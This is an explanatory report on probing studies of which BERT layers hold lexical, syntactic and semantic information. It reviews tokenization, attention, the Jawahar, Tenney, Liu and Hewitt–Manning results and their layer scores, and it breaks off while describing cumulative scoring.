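# Which layers of BERT hold lexical, syntactic and semantic information, and what typing and transcription errors do to them

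## What BERT's layers are and how researchers read them

BERT, short for Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers, is a language model that Google researchers published in October 2018. It takes in a sentence or a pair of sentences and returns a list of numbers for each word or piece of a word, rather than a written reply as a chatbot would. Other programs use those numbers to classify the text, answer questions about it or find the names in it. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, reported record scores on eleven language tasks, and the model soon became researchers' favourite for studying what such networks learn about grammar. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on syntax in models of this family. BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results they collected, and BERT and its variants together account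 for 58%.

BERT is a stack of processing layers, 12 in BERT-base and 24 in BERT-large. Each layer transforms the numbers it receives from the layer below. *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* (Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, 2019) reported that the lower layers hold information about a sentence's words, the middle layers about its grammar and the upper layers about its meaning.

### From a sentence to vectors

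BERT's tokenizer, WordPiece, splits text into tokens using a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 whole words and word fragments. A word in the vocabulary becomes one token, and a missing word becomes several, called subword tokens. For example, if the vocabulary lacked "strawberries" but included "straw" and "berries", the word would become two tokens. The tokenizer often splits misspelled words in the same way. It also puts a special token, [CLS], at the start of every input and a separator after each sentence.

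For each token, the model then looks up three lists of numbers: one for the token itself, one for its position, and one that marks it as part of the first or second sentence. Their sum, which has 768 numbers in BERT-base and 1,024 in BERT-large, is the token's vector at layer 0, before the first layer processes it. The surrounding words don't affect this vector yet, so the token "bank" contributes the same numbers in "river bank" as in "bank loan".

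Every layer above that does two things, both of which come from the transformer, the network design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. The first is attention, which mixes information between tokens. From each token's vector the layer computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. To update one token, it multiplies that token's query with the key of every token in the input, which gives one score per token. It divides the scores by the square root of the key's length, and a function named softmax turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. The result is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight:

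Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all tokens, stacked into tables, and d is the length of a key. Each layer of BERT-base runs 12 such calculations in parallel (16 in BERT-large) and joins the results. Each calculation has its own learned way of making queries, keys and values. In the sentence "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand", if one of these calculations gave "Disney" most of the weight when updating "it", the new vector for "it" would carry information about Disney.

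The second step is a small feed-forward network that processes each token's vector separately, so no information passes between tokens. In BERT-base, it expands each vector from 768 numbers to 3,072 and shrinks it back to 768.

After each of the two steps, the layer adds the result to the vector that went in and rescales the sum. A layer therefore adjusts a vector more than it replaces it, and information from the lowest layers can carry through to much higher ones. Each layer outputs a hidden vector for every token. These vectors are the same length at every layer, so researchers can run the same test on layer 2 and layer 11 and compare the results. BERT's attention also runs in both directions, whereas each token in the GPT models of the same period could draw only on the tokens to its left.

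### How BERT was trained

Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on about 800 million words of books and 2,500 million words of English Wikipedia, using two exercises. In the first, the model has to predict the original tokens at a randomly chosen 15% of positions. A special mask token replaces the original in 80% of these cases, a random token from the vocabulary replaces it in 10%, and the original stays in the remaining 10%. The researchers used this mixture because the mask token never appears in ordinary use and they did not want the model to depend on it. As a result, roughly 1.5% of the training tokens were random substitutes. These were whole vocabulary entries in the wrong place, which makes them quite different from typing errors.

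In the second exercise, the model sees two passages and judges whether the second follows the first in the source. It does in half the pairs, and in the other half the second passage comes from elsewhere in the collection. The finished model got 97% to 98% of these judgements right. It makes them from the final hidden vector of the [CLS] token, so many people use that vector to represent a whole sentence. Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that it is not a meaningful sentence representation without further training on a particular task. Several of the layer studies use it anyway, without that further training.

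Nobody labelled this text for grammar or meaning. Whatever BERT's vectors hold about nouns, subjects or tenses is a by-product of the two exercises.

### Surface, syntactic and semantic information

The three-way division comes from *What you can cram into a single vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018), which introduced ten tests for lists of numbers that represent sentences. Jawahar and colleagues later ran the same tests on BERT.

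Surface information can be read from the tokens without knowing the language. For example, the Disney sentence has twelve words, and one of them is "brand". One surface test is to identify which of six length bands a sentence falls into, and the other is to identify which of 1,000 medium-frequency words it contains. The second also tests lexical information, which is information about individual words.

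Syntactic information concerns sentence structure. The Disney sentence divides into a noun phrase, "The important thing about Disney", and a verb phrase, which is the rest of the sentence. That verb phrase contains a clause with its own verb phrase, "is a global brand". The three syntactic tests involve identifying the sequence of top-level phrases, the depth of the tree that the phrases form, and whether two neighbouring words have been swapped, as in "What you are doing out there?"

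Semantic information concerns what a sentence means. Here, it includes the facts that the sentence describes the present, that Disney is a company, and that "it" refers to Disney. Replacing "brand" with "spoon" would leave the sentence grammatical but make it nonsensical. One of the five semantic tests is to detect whether a noun or verb has been replaced in this way. Another is to detect whether two joined clauses have been reversed, as in "I can still feel each one, but they might be only memories." The other three are to identify the tense of the main verb, whether its subject is singular or plural, and whether its object is singular or plural.

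Conneau and colleagues classed their tests of tense and number as semantic, though many readers would call these grammar. They reasoned that a model that treats words as indivisible units has no access to endings such as "-ed" and must rely on what the sentence denotes, but they conceded that the boundary is "somewhat arbitrary". Their reasoning only partly fits BERT, because its tokenizer splits some words. The semantic label is therefore debatable for three of the five semantic tests, as is any claim about "semantic layers" that relies on them.

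Later papers have again changed which features belong to which category. *Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation*, a 2026 paper on small language models, studies BERT's layer 8 because different layers supposedly hold different kinds of information. Its summary of Jawahar and colleagues lists part of speech among the surface features, but neither of their surface tests involved part of speech.

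### The older language-processing pipeline

A second set of tests is based on how engineers built language software before models like BERT. They wrote or trained a separate program for each kind of analysis and ran the programs in sequence, so that later ones could use the output of earlier ones. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) tests whether BERT's layers reproduce these steps in the following order.

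| Step | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | The word class of each word | "brand" is a noun |
| Parsing | Which words form phrases, and which word depends on which | "is a global brand" is a verb phrase |
| Entity recognition | Which words name something, and what kind of thing | "Disney" is an organisation |
| Semantic role labelling | Who did what to whom | In "Mary pushed John", Mary is the pusher |
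| Coreference resolution | Which expressions refer to the same thing | "it" is Disney |

The examples come from *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019), which turned these steps into tests for hidden vectors. Tagging and parsing belong to syntax, while roles and coreference are closer to meaning. Nothing in the list corresponds to sentence length. The pipeline tests also apply to a word, a phrase or a pair of phrases, whereas the tests of Conneau and colleagues apply to whole sentences. Two studies of "syntax in BERT" can therefore measure rather different things.

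### What a probe is

Nearly all of this research relies on probes. A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a linguistic property, such as the tense of the main verb, from the hidden vectors of a frozen model.

1. The researcher freezes BERT, so that none of its weights can change. Otherwise, as Tenney, Das and Pavlick note, the model could rearrange its vectors to suit the test.
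2. She collects sentences with known answers. Conneau and colleagues used 100,000 for training and 10,000 each for tuning and testing, with as many past-tense sentences as present-tense ones. An automatic parser supplied the labels.
3. She runs every sentence through BERT and saves the vectors from one layer. For a question about the sentence this is often the [CLS] vector, and for a question about a word it is the vector of that word's token or tokens.
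4. She trains a small classifier to tell past from present with those vectors as its only input.
5. She scores it on the test sentences, which it has not seen. In this test no main-verb form occurs in both training and test data, so the classifier cannot get by on a memorised list of verbs.
6. She goes back to step 3 and repeats the work for the next layer, with a fresh classifier each time.

The result is one score per layer. The scores plotted from the first layer to the last form a layer profile, and when people say where BERT "stores" tense, they usually mean the layer with the highest score. Guessing would score 50% on the tense test, while always giving the same answer would score 0.5% on the test of which of 1,000 words a sentence contains, so raw scores from different tests can't be compared directly.

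*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines a probe as a function g that maps f_l(x), the vector that layer l of the model f produces for a text x, to a label z. The probe's score depends on the model and the layer, and also on the choice of g and the data used to train it.

A high score means that a classifier of that kind can recover the property from that layer's vectors. With suitable controls, a higher score at layer 9 than at layer 3 means that the property is easier to extract at layer 9. Neither result shows that BERT uses the property when it predicts a word, because researchers train the probe separately, after the model, and its score does not measure how BERT makes its own predictions. A high score also does not show that the probe found the answer in the way its name suggests. Conneau and colleagues got good scores on tense from a plain average of word vectors, which ignores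 word order. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence, so a probe could do well without identifying the main verb. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as on the material. A low score is also weak evidence that a property is absent, because another probe may find a pattern that the first one missed.

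Among the probing studies that Graichen and colleagues collected, the number on models that read in both directions, as BERT does, fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, after Belinkov's critique had appeared in a journal. Much of the evidence on BERT's layers is therefore several years old.

### Two questions about the layers

The first question is whether surface, syntactic and semantic information peak at successively higher layers of BERT, a claim this report calls the layer ordering. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, describe syntax before semantics as the emerging consensus about today's much larger models, and their own measurements partly confirm it. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) instead reports that probes' success at recovering the input token from each layer's vector did not change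 steadily with depth, and it cautions against picturing the layers as a smooth passage from words to meaning.

The second question is whether the order holds when the input contains errors. Conneau and colleagues took their test sentences from a collection of books that also supplied about a quarter of BERT's training text. The layer profiles that Jawahar and colleagues drew from those tests therefore describe the model on the kind of prose it was trained on. At the end of their paper, Jawahar and colleagues suggest trying the experiments on text with more variable structure, such as "noisy user generated content" and languages whose word order is freer than that of English. A typing error enters the model at layer 0, as a wrong token or a run of fragments, and its effects pass to the layers above. The lower layers might correct for the error and leave the rest of the profile unchanged, or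 the middle and upper layers might lose some of their information about grammar and meaning.

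## Testing one layer at a time

The claim that BERT's lower layers hold information about words, its middle layers grammar and its upper layers meaning rests largely on one table of scores. Jawahar and colleagues produced the table by running ten probing tests on the [CLS] vector from each of the 12 layers of BERT-base. They used the uncased version, which converts all text to lower case. Preliminary trials with BERT-large gave similar results.

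Using the [CLS] vector puts the lowest layers at a disadvantage. At layer 0 this vector is identical for all sentences, because attention brings in information from the other tokens only from layer 1 on. A low score at layer 1 may therefore mean only that little has reached [CLS] yet, even if the word vectors hold the information being tested.

As a baseline, the researchers repeated every test on an untrained BERT, the same network with random weights. This matters because random networks can do surprisingly well. Conneau and colleagues had found that an untrained recurrent network, given ready-made word vectors, scored 89.2% on the tense test. Subtracting the untrained score from the trained one gives the gain from training.

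### Ten sentence tests

The table shows the percentage of correct answers at five of the twelve layers. "Chance" is the score for always giving the most common answer.

| Test | Group | Chance | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length: which of six length bands the sentence falls into | Surface | 20.0 | 93.9 | 94.2 | 83.7 | 80.1 | 69.5 | 3 |
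| Word content: which of 1,000 words it contains | Surface | 0.5 | 24.9 | 69.8 | 56.9 | 47.9 | 49.1 | 4 |
| Tree depth: how many levels its phrase tree has, from 5 to 12 | Syntactic | 17.9 | 35.9 | 39.4 | 40.1 | 38.5 | 34.7 | 6 |
| Top phrases: which of 20 patterns its top-level phrases follow | Syntactic | 5.0 | 63.6 | 71.3 | 84.1 | 83.1 | 76.5 | 7 |
| Word order: whether two neighbouring words have changed places | Syntactic | 50.0 | 50.3 | 74.4 | 83.0 | 87.0 | 86.4 | 9 |
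| Tense: whether the main verb is past or present | Semantic | 50.0 | 82.2 | 87.6 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 89.5 | 9 |
| Subject number: whether the main subject is singular or plural | Semantic | 50.0 | 77.6 | 81.9 | 87.4 | 87.6 | 84.0 | 6 |
| Object number: the same for the direct object | Semantic | 50.0 | 76.7 | 81.4 | 82.2 | 81.8 | 78.7 | 7 |
| Odd word: whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original | Semantic | 50.0 | 49.9 | 59.0 | 61.6 | 63.4 | 65.2 | 12 |
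| Clause order: whether two joined clauses have changed places | Semantic | 50.0 | 53.9 | 58.1 | 74.8 | 78.7 | 74.9 | 9 |

In the top-phrases test, for example, the probe has to identify the pattern of a sentence's top-level phrases, choosing from the 19 most common patterns plus "other". In "Then very dark gray letters on a black screen appeared," the pattern is an adverb phrase ("Then"), a noun phrase ("very dark gray letters on a black screen") and a verb phrase ("appeared"). At layer 1 the probe is right for 63.6% of sentences, but it reaches 54.6% on the untrained network, so training adds only 9.0 points. At layer 7 it scores 84.1% on the trained model and 44.6% on the untrained one, a gain of 39.5 points. By layer 12 the score on the trained model has dropped to 76.5%.

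Layer 7 has the highest raw score, but layers 9 and 10 have the largest gain over the untrained network, at 39.8 points each, because the untrained network's score keeps falling with depth. Scores stay between 83.1% and 84.1% from layer 6 to layer 9, and they might not go much higher. The test takes its answers from an automatic parser, and when one of Conneau's team checked 200 of them by hand, 84% were right. A probe that always gave the truly correct answer would therefore score about the same as layer 7.

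### Where the scores peak

The surface tests fit the layer ordering well. Sentence length is easiest to read at layer 3 (96.2%) and becomes steadily harder after that. The untrained network scores between 90.9% and 92.5% at every layer, so from layer 6 upwards it preserves length better than the trained one. Jawahar's team suggest that training makes the model store more complex information at the expense of basic facts like length. Word content peaks at layer 4, falls to 42.8% at layer 11 and recovers slightly at layer 12. The recovery makes sense because the last layer has to supply the original tokens during training.

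The syntactic and semantic tests are much less clearly separated by layer than the surface tests. The syntactic tests peak at layers 6, 7 and 9, an average of 7.3, and the semantic tests peak at layers 9, 6, 7, 12 and 9, an average of 8.6. The averages differ by little more than one layer, and three of the five semantic tests (tense, subject number and object number) peak at the same three layers as the syntactic tests.

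Those three are also the tests whose semantic label is debatable. Moving them to the syntactic group would make the ordering look cleaner, with six syntactic tests averaging layer 7.3 and the two remaining semantic tests averaging layer 10.5. But the ordering would then depend on just those two semantic tests. The clause-order test peaks at layer 9, the same layer as the syntactic test of word order. The odd-word test peaks at the top layer, but BERT is not good at it. Its best score is 65.2%, compared with 50% for guessing, 73.3% for Conneau's untrained recurrent network and 81.2% for human judges.

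*A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a survey of more than 150 studies of the model, calls the conclusion about semantics "surprising" because only one semantic task reached its best score at the last layer, while three others peaked around the middle and then got considerably worse. From each task's best layer to layer 12, the score falls by 4.1 points for subject number, 3.8 for clause order and 3.5 for object number, but barely changes for tense.

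Tense scores peak at layer 9, but the peak means very little, because the scores from layer 5 to layer 12 all lie between 89.5% and 90.0%. With 10,000 test sentences, the standard error of a score near 90% is about 0.3 points, not counting any variation in how the probes trained. These differences are too small to show that layer 9 is where BERT holds tense.

The ordering is still weak when layers are ranked by their gain over the untrained model. Subject number then peaks at layer 9 instead of 6, top phrases at 9 and 10, and object number at layer 1. The syntactic average becomes 8.2 and the semantic average 8.0, so the order reverses. The object-number result looks like an accident, however. The untrained model scored only 50.4% at layer 1, which is chance, and 63.5% one layer higher, so one probe may have failed to learn. Replacing layer 1 with layer 7, which has the next largest gain,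 raises the semantic average to 9.2 and restores the original order, so the order depends on one doubtful baseline score.

Scores for surface information are highest at layers 3 and 4. Scores on most of the other tests rise quickly somewhere between layers 2 and 6 and then level off, and many decline slightly at the end. The score for top phrases rises from 71.3% to 81.3% between layers 4 and 5, and the score for clause order from 58.1% to 71.1% between layers 4 and 6.

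Researchers still use these ten tests. *MoLEx* (2025) repeated them on every layer of RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) applies tests from the same set to large language models and sorts the tests into two groups, surface and semantic, with no separate group for syntax. That simplification is reasonable, given how much the syntactic and semantic groups overlap in BERT.

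### From word order to sentence structure

Two other experiments from 2019 also found a change at around layer 4. In *Open Sesame*, Lin, Tan and Frank (2019) trained a probe to find the token at a given position in a sentence, from the second to the ninth, looking at one token's vector at a time. The probe was almost always right with vectors from layers 1 to 3, but its accuracy dropped sharply from layer 4, especially for tokens further into the sentence. BERT receives information about position only at layer 0, so the layers above can only preserve it or lose it.

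To see whether sentence structure takes its place, Lin and colleagues trained a probe to find the main auxiliary, the helping verb that belongs to the main clause. In all the training sentences this was also the first auxiliary, as in "the cat will sleep". In the test sentences another auxiliary came first, as in "the cat that can meow will sleep", so a probe that had only learned to choose the first auxiliary would fail on every one. Trained on BERT-base's vectors, the probe was nearly perfect from layer 4 to layer 11. The researchers put the best point at about layer 6, or layer 12 in BERT-large.

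When the probe had to find the subject noun, phrases such as "the queen's bee" misled it at every layer of both BERT-base and BERT-large. Lin and colleagues suspect this is because "'s" can also be short for "is", which would make "queen" look like a subject. With "the queen bee", the probe did well on BERT-base but worse than chance on BERT-large, a result they could not explain. BERT's representation of sentence structure seems to rely partly on local cues.

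Jawahar and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. They trained a small network to rebuild BERT's [CLS] vector from the words' layer 0 vectors and a label for each word's role. They tried six kinds of label: the word's position counted from the left, its position counted from the right, both positions together, its place in the parse tree, its place in a random tree, and one label shared by every word. The closer the reconstruction, the more the labels resemble the vector's structure.

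Counting from the left or the right gave the smallest error at layers 1 to 4, and the parse tree gave the smallest error at layers 5 to 12. At layer 7 the mean squared error was 0.0179 for real trees, 0.0201 for counting from the left and 0.0237 for random trees. The differences are very small, as Rogers and colleagues object, but they favor the parse tree for eight layers in a row, and random trees do not produce the effect.

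### Phrases and single words

In another experiment, Jawahar and colleagues found syntactic information in BERT's lowest layers. They took 3,000 short phrases labelled by type, such as noun phrases and verb phrases, and 500 spans of text that were not labelled phrases. For each one, they joined the hidden vectors of its first and last tokens, the product of those two vectors and their difference into a single vector. They then clustered these vectors into ten groups without using the type labels.

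The researchers scored the groups by normalized mutual information, which is 0 when the groups are unrelated to the phrase types and 1 when they match perfectly. The score was 0.38 at layer 1, 0.30 at layer 4, 0.16 at layer 8 and 0.19 at layer 12. They concluded that the lower layers capture information about phrases and that this information becomes diluted in the higher layers.

This fits poorly with their own layer ordering, since the type of a phrase is a syntactic property. It also conflicts with the results of Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), who trained linear probes on 17 tasks involving single words and pairs of words in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*. In the chunking task, which splits sentences into the same kinds of phrases, the probes scored 69.9 at layer 0 of BERT-base, 75.6 at layer 1 and 92.6 at layer 7, the best layer.

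The two methods measure different things, which probably explains the conflict. Clustering works well only if phrase type is one of the main differences between the vectors. That may well be true at layer 1, because a phrase's first word often reveals its type, as "to" does in "to demonstrate". In higher layers, the vectors also reflect the surrounding sentence, so phrase type accounts for a smaller share of the differences. A trained probe can ignore the other differences and pick out phrase type. On this reading, the information about phrases is still there at layer 7 and is even easier for a classifier to extract.

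In their other tests, Liu and colleagues found several kinds of information close together in the middle of the stack. In BERT-base, part-of-speech tagging peaked at layer 6, and the tests for grammatical links and links of meaning between two words both peaked at layer 9. In BERT-large, tagging peaked at layers 13 and 14, and both link tests peaked at layer 17.

Coreference scores peaked later, at layer 11 of BERT-base and layer 21 of BERT-large. The BERT-base peak is weak evidence because the score rose only from 74.9 at layer 0 to 76.9. In BERT-large it rose from 73.8 to 81.1, mostly after layer 17, which is better evidence that some information about meaning becomes easier to read near the top. Liu and colleagues doubt that higher layers exist to encode meaning. They think some semantic information more likely appears there because it happens to help the model with its training tasks.

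Rogers and colleagues note that the evidence on phrases is contradictory. Tenney, Das and Pavlick measured how much each added layer helps and found basic syntax in the early layers, while Liu's probes did best on tagging and chunking in the middle layers. The studies used different tests, so it is hard to say which difference in method caused the disagreement.

For one of the 17 tasks, Liu and colleagues trained probes to mark the words in learners' English that need correcting. The score in BERT-base rose from 12.6 at layer 0 to 40.1 at layer 7, then levelled off from layer 9 and reached 43.3 at layer 11. Probes therefore detect grammatical errors best in fairly high layers, above the best layer for chunking.

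### Agreement between subject and verb

In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural, even though the singular "cabinet" comes right before it. Choosing the right form requires finding the subject rather than the nearest noun. Jawahar and colleagues used subject-verb agreement to test each layer for syntactic information. They replaced the verb with a mask token and trained a probe to predict from that token's vector whether the verb was singular or plural. Then they sorted the test sentences by how many nouns between the subject and the verb differed from the subject in being singular or plural.

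The last row of the table comes from Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, who tested the complete model without a probe.

| Scores by number of intervening nouns | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, layer 1 | 90.9 | 40.4 | 23.2 | 21.5 | 20.0 |
| Probe, layer 7 | 95.5 | 72.4 | 53.0 | 43.5 | 41.1 |
| Probe, layer 8 | 95.7 | 75.7 | 58.7 | 48.9 | 45.5 |
| Probe, layer 9 | 95.5 | 73.8 | 58.0 | 50.3 | 48.9 |
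| Probe, layer 12 | 94.1 | 62.8 | 51.1 | 46.0 | 46.4 |
| BERT-base's own predictions | not tested | 97 | 97 | 96 | 97 |

When no noun comes between the subject and the verb, the choice of layer hardly matters, and even layer 1 scores 90.9. Layer 8 is best with one or two intervening nouns, and layer 9 is best with three or four. The subject and verb are on average 1.5 words apart when there are no intervening nouns and 13.3 words apart when there are four. Jawahar and colleagues take these results as a sign that BERT needs its deeper layers to relate words that are far apart.

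The scores on the hard sentences are very low, though. If they are read as accuracy, a score of 20 on a question with two possible answers is much worse than guessing, which suggests that the probe at layer 1 nearly always follows the intervening nouns. By layer 9 the hardest sentences score about 49, so the deeper layers only improve from systematically wrong to roughly chance.

Goldberg's results show that the model itself does far better than that. He also masked the verb, but compared BERT's scores for its two possible forms, such as "have" and "has". He used sentences from the same collection but left out those with "is" or "are", where a word after the verb can reveal the answer. BERT-base chose the right form in 96% to 97% of cases, however many nouns came between the subject and the verb. When random content words replaced the real ones, it was still right 83% of the time, so it was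 not relying on meaning alone.

BERT computes those predictions from the layer 12 vector of the masked token. That vector must therefore contain the subject's number in some form, yet a probe trained on layer 12 scored 46.4 on the hardest sentences. If most of its training sentences had no nouns between the subject and the verb, the probe may have learned to follow the nearest noun. The peak at layers 8 and 9 shows where this probe did best, which may not be where BERT works out agreement. Rogers and colleagues credit the peak to Goldberg, but he did not test separate layers, and the figures match the layer scores of Jawahar and colleagues.

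### Parse trees as distances

All the probes so far predict labels. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked instead whether the hidden vectors contain a sentence's entire parse tree. They used dependency trees, in which each word is attached to the word that governs it.

Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* explains the idea with the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The sentence contains the words "the store was out of food", but it is the chef who was out of food. The parse tree links "chef" directly to "was", so they are one step apart, while the path from "store" to "was" takes four steps, through "to", "ran" and "chef". The number of steps between every pair of words is enough to rebuild the tree, by linking the pairs that are one step apart.

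The structural probe tests whether distances between hidden vectors can reproduce those numbers of steps. A hidden vector also contains much that has nothing to do with syntax, so the probe first multiplies it by a matrix B, which can keep some directions of the vector and shrink others. For words i and j with hidden vectors h_i and h_j, the squared distance is then:

d_B(h_i, h_j)² = (B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ (B(h_i − h_j))

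The squared distance between two words is the sum of the squares of the numbers in B(h_i − h_j). Suppose, with made-up numbers, that B turns the difference between "chef" and "was" into (0.6, 0.8) and the difference between "store" and "was" into (1.6, 1.2). The squared distances are then 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 and 2.56 + 1.44 = 4, which match the distances in the parse tree.

Training looks for the B that brings all these distances as close as possible to the numbers of steps in the true trees:

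min over B of Σ_s (1/|s|²) Σ_{i,j} | d_T(w_i, w_j) − d_B(h_i, h_j)² |

Here d_T is the number of steps between two words in the tree, s is a sentence and |s| is its length. Dividing by |s|² stops long sentences, which have more pairs of words, from counting too much. The same B is used for every sentence. Hewitt and Manning used the squared distance because it gave better results than the plain one, though they could not say why. They trained the probe on newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection with hand-corrected parses. When BERT had split a word into pieces, they averaged the vectors of the pieces.

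The probe's score is the percentage of links that match the true tree when the words of each test sentence are connected by the shortest possible set of links. Linking each word to its neighbour scores 48.9%. The vectors of ELMo, an earlier language model, score 26.8% at the bottom layer, where they carry no context, and 59.8% after an untrained layer with random weights has mixed in the surrounding words. Layer 7 of BERT-base scores 79.8%, and layers 15 and 16 of BERT-large score 82.5% and 81.7%. The gap between 59.8% and 79.8% is the main evidence that the trees come from BERT's training and not from the probe.

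A second version of the probe fits the squared length of each transformed vector to the word's depth in the tree. The word with the smallest value should be the root, on which all the others depend. The probe identifies the root in 88.0% of sentences at layer 7 of BERT-base and in 90.1% at layer 16 of BERT-large. Restricting B to 64 or 128 dimensions did not reduce accuracy, so the syntactic information takes up a small part of the vectors' 768 or 1,024 dimensions.

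Rogers and colleagues report that the structural probe works best at layers 6 to 9 of BERT-base and layers 14 to 19 of BERT-large. Both ranges run from about the middle of the network to about three-quarters of the way up. The syntactic tests on [CLS] peak in the same range, though they used different vectors, labels and probes, and Rogers and colleagues describe a wide consensus among studies that syntactic information peaks there. The structural probe has no semantic counterpart, so it can't show whether semantic information comes later.

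*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) studied 32 open-weight large language models and found that the syntactic features extracted by probing did not predict how well a model did on targeted tests of English syntax. So a layer where syntax trees are easy to read may matter little for the model's behaviour. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) found that structural probes tend to link words merely because they are close together, and do poorly on deeply nested structures. The probes still recovered far more correct links than a linear baseline.

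Diego-Simón and colleagues also found that ungrammatical verb forms interfere with the probe. In a small trial in Hewitt's earlier blog post, a plural verb followed a singular subject, and the layer 16 vectors of BERT-large still placed the subject and verb close together. Hewitt's trial was a single example, whereas Diego-Simón and colleagues used controlled sets of sentences, so a wrong verb form probably does disturb the tree that a probe recovers, even when the vectors keep the subject and verb close together.

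## Measuring how much each added layer helps

Probing each layer separately cannot show where information first appears. If a probe recognises phrases well at layer 7, the information may have arisen there or been carried up from layer 3. To tell these cases apart, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) gave a probe the lowest layer, added the others one at a time, and recorded how much each addition raised the score. The tasks came out in the order used in older language software, with part-of-speech tagging lowest and coreference highest. The researchers also measured how much weight a probe puts on each layer when it can use them all, and those weights were centred much higher in the network.

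### Edge probing

The tests come from Tenney, Xia and colleagues, who named the method edge probing because it breaks each kind of analysis into labelled links, or edges, between parts of a sentence. The researcher marks one or two spans of text, and the probe predicts the type of a single span or the relation between two. For example, if "eat" and "strawberry ice cream" are marked, the probe should predict that the ice cream is the thing eaten.

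The probe receives only the hidden vectors of the tokens inside the marked spans. It combines the vectors in each span into one, using a weighted sum with learned weights. If there are two spans, it joins their vectors. A small two-layer network then assigns each possible label a value between 0 and 1. Information about the rest of the sentence can reach the probe only if BERT's attention has already brought it into the vectors of the marked tokens.

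This test is fairer to the lowest layers than one on the [CLS] vector, because a word's own vector contains information about that word even at layer 0. It is also easier than real parsing. The entity probe, for example, receives "Disney" already marked as a name and only has to choose a type, such as person, place or organisation, so its scores can't be compared with those of a complete entity recogniser.

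The table lists the eight tasks. The last two columns give the F1 scores of Tenney, Xia and colleagues' probes on BERT-large, first with the embeddings alone and then with a learned mix of all layers. F1 combines the share of a probe's labels that are right with the share of the true labels it finds.

| Task | Marked text | Right answer | Embeddings only | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | "brand" | Noun | 88.1 | 96.9 |
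| Constituent labelling | "is a global brand" | Verb phrase | 69.0 | 87.0 |
| Dependency labelling | "Atmosphere" and "fun" in "Atmosphere is always fun" | Subject | 80.2 | 95.4 |
| Entity labelling | "Disney" | Organisation | 91.8 | 96.5 |
| Semantic role labelling | "pushed" and "Mary" in "Mary pushed John" | The pusher | 76.5 | 92.3 |
| Coreference | "Disney" and "it" | Same thing | 75.7 | 91.4 |
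| Semantic proto-roles | "endorsed" and "It" in "It endorsed the White House strategy" | Was aware, existed afterwards | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Relation classification | "burst" and "pressure" in "The burst has been caused by water hammer pressure" | Cause and effect | 56.2 | 82.4 |

Proto-roles are fine-grained properties of a participant in an event, such as whether it was aware of what it was doing. BERT's layers add only 6.2 points on one set of proto-role sentences and 2.5 on a second set taken from web text. Gains on phrases and dependencies are much larger, and Tenney, Xia and colleagues concluded that context helps more with syntax than with meaning.

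Relation classification looks like an exception, with a gain of 26 points. However, many of its examples may be easy because a word like "caused" reveals the answer. A probe given the context-free word vectors of ELMo, an earlier language model, and an unordered list of the words in the sentence recovered more than 70% of the gain from the full ELMo model. A rise in this score at some layer may therefore mean only that information about such a word has reached the marked tokens.

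Edge probing is still in use. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) builds on it to study how large language models handle analogies. For complex analogies, probing the models' internal states could extract information that prompting did not always bring out.

### Layer weights and their centre of gravity

To use all layers at once, a probe mixes them. For token i it computes

m_i = γ · Σ_ℓ s_ℓ h_i,ℓ

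where h_i,ℓ is the token's hidden vector at layer ℓ, the sum runs from layer 0 to the top layer L, and γ is a learned number that scales the result. The weights s_ℓ come out of a softmax, as the attention weights do. The probe learns them along with its other parameters, separately for each task. A large s_ℓ means that the vectors of layer ℓ were useful for that task.

The centre of gravity reduces the weights to one number, the average layer:

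centre of gravity = Σ_ℓ ℓ · s_ℓ

A hypothetical model with three layers above the embeddings might have weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3 at layers 0 to 3. Its centre of gravity would be 0 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9.

In BERT-large, a probe that puts all its weight on layer 12 has the same centre of gravity as a probe that weights all 25 sets of vectors equally. Tenney, Das and Pavlick therefore also measured how far the weights depart from an even spread, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

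K = Σ_ℓ s_ℓ · log(s_ℓ · (L + 1))

K is 0 when every layer has the same weight and reaches its maximum, log(L + 1), when a single layer has all the weight.

### Cumulative scoring and the expected layer

Layer weights come from a probe that has every layer available, so they don't reveal whether the lower layers would have been enough. Cumulative scoring tests this directly. For each task, the researchers trained one probe on layer 0, another on a mix of layers 0 and 1, another on a mix of layers 0 to 2, and so on to the top. That makes 25 probes per task for BERT-large. The gain from layer ℓ is the difference between two neighbouring probes:

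Δ_ℓ = Score(P_ℓ) − Score(P_ℓ−1)

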